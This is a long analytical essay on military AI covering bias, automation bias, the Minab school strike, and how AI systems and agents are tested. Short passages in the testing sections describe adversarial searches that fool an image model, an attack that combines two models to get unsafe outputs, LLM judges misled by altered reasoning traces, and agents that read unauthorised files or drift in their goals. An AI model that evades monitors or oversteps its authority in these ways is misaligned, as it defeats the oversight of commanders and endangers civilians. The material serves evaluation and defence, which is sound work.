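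In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked six models to classify 1,000 reported events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. As a baseline, they used the labels that human researchers had assigned to the events for a widely used conflict database. Half of the events involved state forces and half involved other armed groups.

One model that Muki and Owolabi trained on African conflict data labelled events in Nigeria as violence against civilians 31 percentage points less often when state forces were involved. The model therefore failed statistical parity, and they call this gap severe bias. But its error rates for the two groups of events did not differ significantly, and it classified 97 per cent of the Nigerian events correctly, so most of the gap must already have been in the human labels. State forces may have attacked civilians in a smaller share of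 these events, or the news reports behind the database may have missed some of their attacks.

The errors of a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, were more clearly biased. In Nigeria it recognised real attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had carried them out. Another general-purpose model, Gemma 3 4B, showed statistical bias: it mistook 18 per cent of the battles in Cameroon for attacks on civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding the word "unprovoked" to reports from Nigeria changed the models' labels in 21 per cent of 114 trials, compared with 4 per cent for neutral changes. If an intelligence office used such models to analyse one side's press releases, the results would probably reflect that side's view of the war.

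The general-purpose models in this study had only three to seven billion parameters, and the leading models of late 2026 might do better. Further training on conflict data helped a great deal. The two models that received it confused battles with attacks on civilians less than 2 per cent of the time in Cameroon, with no significant tendency towards either error.

### A defect, an injustice or a political label

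Engineers often treat bias as a defect like any other. On this view, the army should fix the mountain region's false alarms because they are errors, just as it fixes errors over snow. Even a commander with no interest in fairness has a reason to act, since false alarms waste patrols. But an engineer who wants only to reduce the total number of errors will start with the largest region and may never reach the smallest.

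Others see bias mainly as an injustice. Blanchard and Bruun describe a school of thought in which unequal performance reflects inequities in society and is not just a technical accident. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, a talk at the United Nations, the disarmament campaigner Acheson (2025) argues that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. This can happen. If 60 per cent of the canvas-covered lorries in the training data are military and the model has nothing else to go on, it will label 100 per cent of them military. But an army can measure a model's bias by running it on thousands of photographs, which is much harder to do with human analysts.

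The UK Ministry of Defence combines the two views. Its AI directive lists bias among its ethical principles and also requires an analysis of data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias that could cause harm. It does not forbid deliberate bias, but project teams must still consider the ethical harms and mitigate them "as appropriate". An army that penalised missed tanks ten times as heavily as false alarms would therefore have to work out which civilians the extra false alarms would affect. The rule is sensible, although "as appropriate" leaves officials to decide how much mitigation is enough.

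The American government has the opposite concern, that developers distort a model when they try to make it fairer. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, which does not use the word "bias", the Department of War (2026) declared that "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion and social ideology" had no place in the department. It barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and ordered its AI office to set benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days as a primary criterion for buying models.

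In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini model's ability to generate pictures of people after it depicted Second World War German soldiers as black and Asian. Google had tried to make the model show a range of people but had failed to exclude cases where this was plainly false. An intelligence analyst would have no use for a model that altered facts in this way.

Objectivity is easy to define when a question has a known answer, such as whether a particular van belongs to an army, but much harder to define for predictions and advice. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic of the memorandum who asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". A balanced answer can be false, which is a problem if officials reward models for sounding balanced. Kryshtal's *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested nine model configurations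 on 90 conversations about armed conflicts. When users pressed for "balance" in cases where international courts had already assigned responsibility, five of the nine failed 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

The British and American positions differ most clearly on who should build these systems. The UK Ministry of Defence wants diverse teams whose members feel safe raising problems, and SIPRI recommends recruiting developers from varied backgrounds. Such recruitment could help in practice, because someone who grew up in the mountains might have told the contractors that people there hunt from pick-ups. But SIPRI does not measure how much a varied team helps, and an army could get some of the same knowledge by hiring a local adviser.

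The two governments need not disagree about every correction. If engineers add photographs of canvas-covered lorries and the model makes fewer mistakes, its answers become both fairer and more truthful. The choice is harder if they have no new photographs and instead raise the score a vehicle needs before the model flags it in that region. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 per cent and the detection rate from 95 to 85 per cent. Among 10,000 vehicles, the drone would wrongly flag 297 fewer civilian ones and miss ten more military ones. The model would give more correct answers in total and so score higher on a simple benchmark of truthfulness, but a patrol that met one of the ten additional missed vehicles might still object to the change.

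## How operators' reliance turns model errors into harm

Most armies count on a person to approve what an AI system recommends. If a surveillance drone wrongly labels a family's van "military", an analyst could notice the mistake, or a commander could ask for a second look before ordering an attack.

The chance that this person stops a given error is roughly *a* × *d* × *s*, where *a* is the chance that they check the output, *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error, and *s* is the chance that their objection stops the attack. If each is 90 per cent, approval stops about 73 per cent of errors. If *d* falls to 10 per cent, approval stops only about 8 per cent, however conscientious the person is.

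Time mostly affects *a*. An analyst with a minute per vehicle can enlarge the picture, while one with three seconds can do little more than read the label. *d* depends on what the screen shows and what else the analyst can consult. A fresh picture may show a child climbing out of the van, but a map symbol drawn from the model's label cannot show anything the model missed. Authority determines *s*, and much depends on whether the procedure cancels the attack or lets it go ahead when the analyst says nothing.

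### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An analyst who reports the van because the model classified it as military makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a tank because the model did not flag it makes an error of omission. Under-trust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

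A person with calibrated trust relies on a system as much as its reliability in the current conditions justifies. Suppose the drone's model labels 95 per cent of vehicles correctly over dry ground and 70 per cent over snow, while the analyst working alone gets 85 per cent right in both. If there is no time to investigate, the analyst should follow the model over dry ground and their own judgement over snow. The analyst can do this only if someone has measured those rates.

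It is debatable how far these tendencies belong to the technology. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training. But it also cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This seems to be because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

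This can cancel much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, and the analyst, reassured, checks 20 per cent of labels instead of 80 per cent. Even if the analyst catches every error in the labels checked, the share of all labels with an uncaught error falls only from 2 to 1.6 per cent. Browne and Bailey add that people over-trust or under-trust a system depending on how it presents itself and what feedback it gives. Designers can therefore strengthen or weaken this human tendency, but nobody can measure its effect by testing the model alone.

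### Experiments on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, though the participants were civilians. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft and could not see all of it clearly. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Some advisers were described as having had "extensive testing and training", and others as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was correct.

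Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every round right.

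These figures measure how much advice sways people, not how often it misleads them, because they include people who corrected a wrong answer after good advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that is said to have been extensively tested.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials, where participants could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent or so of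 trials and civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the amount of testing made little difference to civilians.

The study's conclusion that under-trust is much more common than automation bias is less secure. Kahn and colleagues base it on their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and they write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, would produce roughly 1,560 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with them. The analysis contains 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer.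 If so, a participant who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as distrusting it.

The gap between cadets and civilians looks real, but training may not be the cause. The cadets volunteered, took part three years later than the civilians, and were much better at the task during practice. The experiment may also understate automation bias in both groups, because everyone committed to an answer before seeing any advice. The drone's analyst sees the model's label first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent opinion. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

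There is even less evidence about language models. Marusich and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o's explanations tested civilians on civilian tasks. Torpey (2026) describes the one military case that has become public in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. One near miss doesn't show how often analysts believe such inventions, and cases in which someone quietly caught the mistake are unlikely to reach the press.

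### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The two Patriot shootdowns happened during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American air-defence battery shot down the British Tornado as it returned to base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It had also received no reply from the aircraft's identification transponder, which British investigators thought had probably failed. On 2 April another battery shot down the American F-18 and killed its pilot.

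Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation whose practice favoured the automatic settings. In the F-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer responded to a false missile track by telling a battery to ready its launchers, but did not tell it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had the authority to prevent the attack but did not realise that doing so required a further order.

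The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that crews had learned to trust the software and that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. But Iraq launched few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone on the coalition's own side.

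Because Patriot did not use machine learning, engineers could find and change the written criteria that led it to classify a Tornado as a missile. Its crews had little time to overrule a classification and little independent evidence to check it against. A learned model would not have eased either constraint, so the same problem applies to newer systems.

Armed forces cannot solve the problem by teaching crews to distrust automation, because crews can also cause harm by rejecting correct information. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken one.

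### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182, most of them children. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, reported by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website.

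A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Unnamed officials have told several news organisations that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted that finding. Senior officials have confirmed that commanders used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven's contribution to this strike has not been established, and the accounts of it come from unnamed sources who disagree.

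The first accounts mostly attributed the error to people rather than technology. In March, officials told the New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and others familiar with the campaign. A fixed site such as the Minab compound would probably have come from a target list people had compiled over decades, and analysts had failed to notice the new wall or record the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared old and new satellite images or searched the internet.

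Later reports described a larger role for software. Torpey summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven. The compound was entered in the system as a military site, based on outdated data, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

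CNN's sources described a different failure, in which senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

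In November, O'Connor's (2026) Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, repeated the allegations of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The last two allegations call for different remedies. Users who assumed that Maven would flag an old record, and took the absence of a flag to mean the record was current, made a classic error of omission. Commanders who saw a warning and overrode it did so because they were in a hurry, not because they trusted the software too much. Both accounts may be true of different people, but a better display would have helped only the first group.

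Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing public contradicts this, since the false record existed before Maven processed it. After the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. These have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check some users had imagined was feasible, though it does not prove the earlier version was defective.

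The role of Anthropic's Claude, which worked alongside Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets.

The Pentagon has released almost nothing. It announced a formal investigation in March, and a general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published the findings, and it has not publicly answered the more than 120 members of Congress who asked in March what role Maven had played. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but a person can make the final decision without any real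 chance of noticing the error.

### When human approval works

According to Albergotti, military lawyers usually scrutinise the list of fixed targets, and in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers confirm that each target is legitimate. But reviewers whose information was as old as the database would have had little reason to doubt the Minab record, and a second reviewer reading the same file would not have helped. Reviewers can catch this kind of error only if they have a separate source, such as a recent satellite image.

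The reviewer also needs time to check each target. Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack. Suppose a proper check takes two hours. Checking 1,000 targets in the two days before an attack would then require 84 people working 12-hour shifts. With 20 people, each target would get only 29 minutes. An army can check fixed sites months ahead, but someone has to check them again when the results go out of date.

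According to Torpey, the Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Saving staff is part of Maven's appeal. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 were doing work that software does better, but any of them might also have noticed signs of civilian use, such as a playground.

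Human approval also fails if the rules discourage operators from rejecting a system's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures may instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with senior commanders rather than the operator's psychology. They suspect this applies to Lavender, the Israeli system that ranks people as possible targets. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

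Designers can make checking more likely. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs prompt users to think critically and verify outputs independently. The drone's software could hide the model's label until the analyst had entered one, and could show the date of every source. The army could also mix 100 vehicles that it knows the model has mislabelled into the analyst's work, taking care that none reaches a commander as a real report. If the analyst catches 60, the army has measured *a* × *d* at about 60 per cent instead of assuming that approval works. These measures take time, so they don't help a crew facing an incoming missile, who depend mainly on limits set beforehand.

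Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the most important question is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries do not get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. After Minab, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment took about a week, but by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third, in which analysts re-examine all the relevant intelligence. An official told CNN that the formal investigation had replaced the third stage. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had meanwhile let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid repeating the mistake.

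## How AI systems are tested and what the tests can show

Before flying the drone, an army needs to estimate how many mistakes the model will make, because its analysts will miss some of them. Testing means collecting evidence about how a system behaves, and evaluation means judging that evidence against stated criteria. The army then decides separately whether to use the system, since that also depends on cost, urgency and what it would do without the system.

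A test directly shows only how the system behaved during the test. To conclude anything about next month's flights, the army also needs a reason to believe those flights will resemble the test in the ways that affect the system's behaviour.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case sets out this reasoning in writing, with claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends starting with a broad claim, such as that the system is safe, and dividing it until each part is specific enough to test. Testers should also write down "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

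Suppose the army wants to claim that, when the fictional surveillance drone flies within its stated conditions, commanders will receive wrong reports about at most 3 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it films. Testers run the model on 5,000 civilian vehicles from flights the developers had no part in, and it mislabels 100. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 2.5 per cent. They then mix 300 mislabelled vehicles into the analysts' ordinary work. The analysts catch 280, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that analysts miss fewer than 10 per cent of mislabelled vehicles.

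Multiplying the two limits gives 0.25 per cent, or 2.5 vehicles in 1,000, which is within the claim. The testers can be only 90 per cent sure of the combined figure, because either result could have been better than it should have been by chance. Each of the four risks could also undermine the figure, so each needs its own claim.

| Risk | Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | Possible defeater |
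|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | The model mislabels under 2.5% of civilian vehicles | 100 errors on 5,000 vehicles | Test flights matched planned flights in height, light and terrain | Heavy rain turns the dry country green |
| Unexplainability | Analysts catch 90% of wrong labels without knowing the model's reasons | 280 of 300 planted errors caught | Analysts worked at normal speed and did not know which errors were planted | A busy week leaves them a third of the time |
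| Tampering | No likely attack pushes errors above these limits | Matching file hashes; four weeks of failed attacks by a red team | The red team had a copy of the model and an enemy's likely materials | An enemy recovers a drone and spends a year on it |
| Bias | The limits hold in every region | A separate error rate for each region | Local people checked the labels | Refugees arrive in unfamiliar vehicles |

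The tests may not support the bias claim even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. If 500 of the 5,000 vehicles came from the mountain region and the model mislabelled ten of them, its error rate there was also 2 per cent. But with so few vehicles, the testers can be confident only that the true rate is below about 3.4 per cent. The army would have to test the model on more than 2,000 vehicles from the mountains or keep the drone out of that region.

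The guidebook warns that assurance cases take a lot of time and that it is hard to calculate how much confidence a whole case justifies. They can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who compiled its safety case, an assurance case about safety, had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The Nimrod had no learned model, but a team rushing to field one could make the same mistake. It would help if people who gain nothing from approval searched for defeaters.

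### Testing stage by stage

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the rules for operational testing of AI, in which independent testers try a system under realistic conditions. Developmental testing comes earlier, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers that stage, but its advice is not binding.

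The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to choose settings. Developers and testers share the third, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The fourth is an independent set that has no examples in common with the others, and testers must keep it from the developers.

Secrecy matters because a supplier that tries often enough can pass a test by luck. If the test is to label 300 vehicles without an error, a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time will pass about once in 20 attempts. A supplier that submitted 20 such models, with unrelated errors, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one passing.

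The independent set must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For the drone, the unfamiliar ones might be vans in snow or pictures from a damaged camera. The AI guidebook also recommends checking separately whether the data are correct and usable (verification) and whether they suit the mission (validation). The photographs of hunters' pick-ups could pass verification against the contractors' labelling rule and still fail validation.

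Testers also have to check what the developers were trying to achieve. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical alarm whose developers earn a bonus for detecting attacks. They would then train it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, and the alarm might go off so often that soldiers could not use it.

Average accuracy can also mislead because a learned model may fail between conditions where it tested well. Engineers who test a gun at ranges of 1,000 and 2,000 metres can estimate its accuracy at 1,500, because they know from physics that accuracy changes smoothly between those points. They also know where it doesn't, such as when the projectile is near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts how a learned model will behave between test points. The drone could label a van correctly from 800 and 1,000 metres but wrongly from 900. The guidebook therefore recommends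 measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and warns that standard statistical test plans tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are.

A model that works on a developer's computer may fail when integrated into the drone. The manual requires testers to examine the model with the sensors, software and people around it, and to consider the effects of compressing it to fit smaller hardware.

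Much of this work can combine live, virtual and constructive testing. In a constructive test, software simulates everything, including the drone and thousands of vehicles. In a virtual test, a real analyst might sit at a real ground station and watch simulated video. In a live test, the real drone flies. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook suggests starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live tests as the system matures. Simulation is cheap and can reproduce dangerous situations safely, but simulated snow may lack the glare that causes the model to make errors over real snow.

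**Trials with users.** The manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions in which it should perform well. They must also assess whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. For example, testers could fly the drone over a snowfield without telling the analysts that the model had not been trained on images of snowfields, then count how many wrong labels the analysts accepted before they stopped trusting the model.

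**Adversarial testing.** Tests of how well a system withstands attack must cover poisoning, evasion and extraction. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook recommends searches in which each result determines the next test. A tester might start with a van that the model only just labels "civilian", then turn it, dirty it or move its shadow, keeping whichever change raises its "military" score. This finds failures much faster than random trials. But if 40 of 200 such attempts succeed, the model's ordinary error rate is not 20 per cent, because the tester chose cases likely to fail. The search also needs a simulator accurate enough that the failures it finds would occur in the real world.

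**Monitoring after fielding.** Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests once the system is in use. Test organisations must support alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or safer mode. They must also make it possible to detect changes in incoming data quickly.

Changes in the data are much easier to detect than changes in the error rate. Software can detect within minutes that the ground has turned white. But somebody has to find out what the vehicles really were before the army can tell that the drone's error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent. The army would need about 600 confirmed cases for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the change. If patrols confirm 100 a week, that takes six weeks.

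The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. It therefore covers the drone's image model but not the language models on GenAI.mil. The department promised to extend the manual when test procedures mature, but its *DoW Manuals & Publications* list showed no change as of July 2026. The only newer testing manual in the series is *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026).

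The AI guidebook, which describes the testing of generative AI as in its infancy, also seems to be unchanged. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no later edition in June 2026, but the log is incomplete because it also omits the autonomy guidebook. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* web page, formal policy on developmental testing of AI was "not yet available" in May 2026. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that in March officials planned to revise their wider policies on weapon testing by the end of the year.

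### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. The true rate may be far lower, but testers would need more trials to show that.

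To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A drone that films 1,000 civilian vehicles a week would have to fly for 30 weeks without misidentifying one, and somebody would have to confirm what each vehicle was. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would then need about 47,000 trials. If engineers retrained the model to fix the failure, the trials of the old version would no longer count directly, because the new version might make different mistakes.

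Separate claims also need separate tests. Suppose the army wants a bound of 1 per cent for every combination of four regions, three kinds of terrain and three times of day. It would need 300 trials without a failure for each of the 36 combinations, or 10,800 in total.

The rule assumes that trials are independent, and trials of AI systems often are not. A patch of fog or a dirty lens can spoil every label the drone produces on a flight. If the drone labels 30,000 vehicles correctly on 30 flights, the testers have only 30 trials for faults of this kind, and can say only that they affect fewer than about one flight in ten. The rule would give a bound of 1 in 10,000 only if all 30,000 labels were independent.

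The trials must also represent the conditions of use. Suppose the model passes *n* trials over dry ground, but a share *s* of the vehicles it will film are in snow, where nobody has tested it. In the worst case it gets every one of those wrong, so the bound for the whole mission is

(1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*

If *s* is 5 per cent, 300 error-free trials support a bound of about 6 per cent, and even a million would not bring it below 5 per cent. This bound is pessimistic, since the model will probably label some vans in snow correctly, but that judgement is an engineer's opinion and not a test result. Distribution shift is therefore worse for safety evidence than a shortage of trials, because the army cannot fix it by running more of the same tests.

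An adaptive enemy breaks the assumption more completely because the enemy chooses the inputs. In 30,000 trials with random paint patterns, testers would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding the one-in-a-million pattern that disguises a tank, but an enemy who knew the pattern could use it every time. No number of random trials protects against this. A better measure is how much skill, time and access a red team needed to cause a failure, though this applies only to attackers no better than the red team.

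### Why agents are harder to test

The drone's image model at least does the same calculations on every picture. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing", but its manual on operational testing would not cover any of these agents that run on language models.

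In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. Command and control is the work of directing forces. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and looked for the assumptions behind each practice about the system being tested. They found eight, and argue that all of them hold less well for AI agents.

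| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves an attack unprotected |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system's connections stay the same | An ally plugs in another agent after approval |
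| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | The agent's memory grows while its software stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts that work alone will work together | Agents planning supplies and strikes assume different troop positions |
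| A person can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent produces decisions faster than an officer can review them |

The assumption about memory is especially hard to meet. In one of the study's invented scenarios, an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group and briefs each new watch. It passes on its guesses and observations without marking which is which, and both affect what it does next. After a month it may behave quite differently from the agent that passed the tests, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has installed an update. Wiping its memory every day would restore the tested agent, but would also remove the ability to remember that the navy wanted it for.

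Changes in an agent's goal may be just as hard to judge. An agent that moves a distant convoy to the top of its list may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output is the same in both cases.

Experiments support some of these concerns. Richard and colleagues cite a test in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. They also cite a review of ten designs for coordinating several agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents provide further support.

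The study contains no experiments. It infers that agents strain the methods by comparing descriptions of both. It also relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and testers may use unpublished informal methods. The researchers chose their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. The last of the eight assumptions, human supervision, looks like the most urgent after the strike on Minab, but the researchers left it largely unassessed because assessing it requires experiments on people and a stable measure of the agent's own performance.

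The finding that agents weaken "all eight" assumptions also depends on the study's definition of an agent, which includes seven properties, among them lasting memory, flexible goals and a growing set of tools. If an army bought an agent with a fixed set of tools and no memory between tasks, several of the problems would shrink. The study is stronger evidence against using old methods to test agents with all seven properties than against using agents at all.

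Richard and colleagues conclude that armies can still support narrower claims, provided that some immature methods improve. Of the ten claims they propose, three are about whether testers can specify an agent's behaviour, three are about whether they can detect, diagnose and correct changes in it, and four are about groups of agents. For example, an army might be able to support the claim that a planning agent, when it plans supply routes with six named tools, never issues an order without approval and varies between identical runs by no more than a stated amount. The available evidence cannot support the broader claim that the agent is reliable.

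To support such a claim, testers have to examine every step the agent took, because an agent can reach a sound final plan through unsafe steps, such as reading files it had no authority to open. People cannot check thousands of long records, so developers often use another language model to judge them. But in one experiment the study cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to finding suspicious cases than to certifying a system.

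### Restricting where and how a system works

The easiest way to make a claim true is often to narrow the conditions it covers. If the army forbids flights over snow, *s* falls to zero in the formula above and the tests over dry ground become relevant again. The ban has to work in practice, so the drone's software could be set to stop labelling when too much of the picture is white. An agent can be restricted in a similar way by giving it one defined role and a fixed list of tools.

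An operational design domain is harder to define for war than for driverless cars, because an enemy may deliberately push a system outside its approved conditions. For example, an enemy who learns that a drone stops labelling objects over white ground may spread white sheets.

Runtime limits apply to actions rather than conditions. A separate program checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks any that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might require a named officer's approval before the agent moves a unit that is protecting an attack. Runtime limits are the most convincing protection for an agent with dangerous tools because engineers can write the checker as conventional software and inspect it line by line, which they cannot do with the agent. However, somebody has to think of each rule and express it exactly. A rule against moving a particular unit is easy to enforce,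 but a rule against endangering the operation is almost as hard to define as good planning.

### Fallback modes

Some systems use runtime assurance, which means they switch to a safer method when the learned model seems unreliable. A monitor checks the input, the model's output and the state of the system, and selects either the model or a simpler alternative.

Suppose the drone films 1,000 civilian vehicles and the model mislabels 20. A monitor catches 16 of those errors but also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 correct labels. An analyst labels all 114 flagged pictures without the model's help and gets 5 per cent wrong, or about six. With the four errors the monitor missed, the total is about ten, half as many as without the monitor. But if the monitor is too sensitive and wrongly flags 392 correct labels, the analyst labels 408 pictures and gets about 20 wrong. The total is then about 24, more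 than the 20 errors without a monitor.

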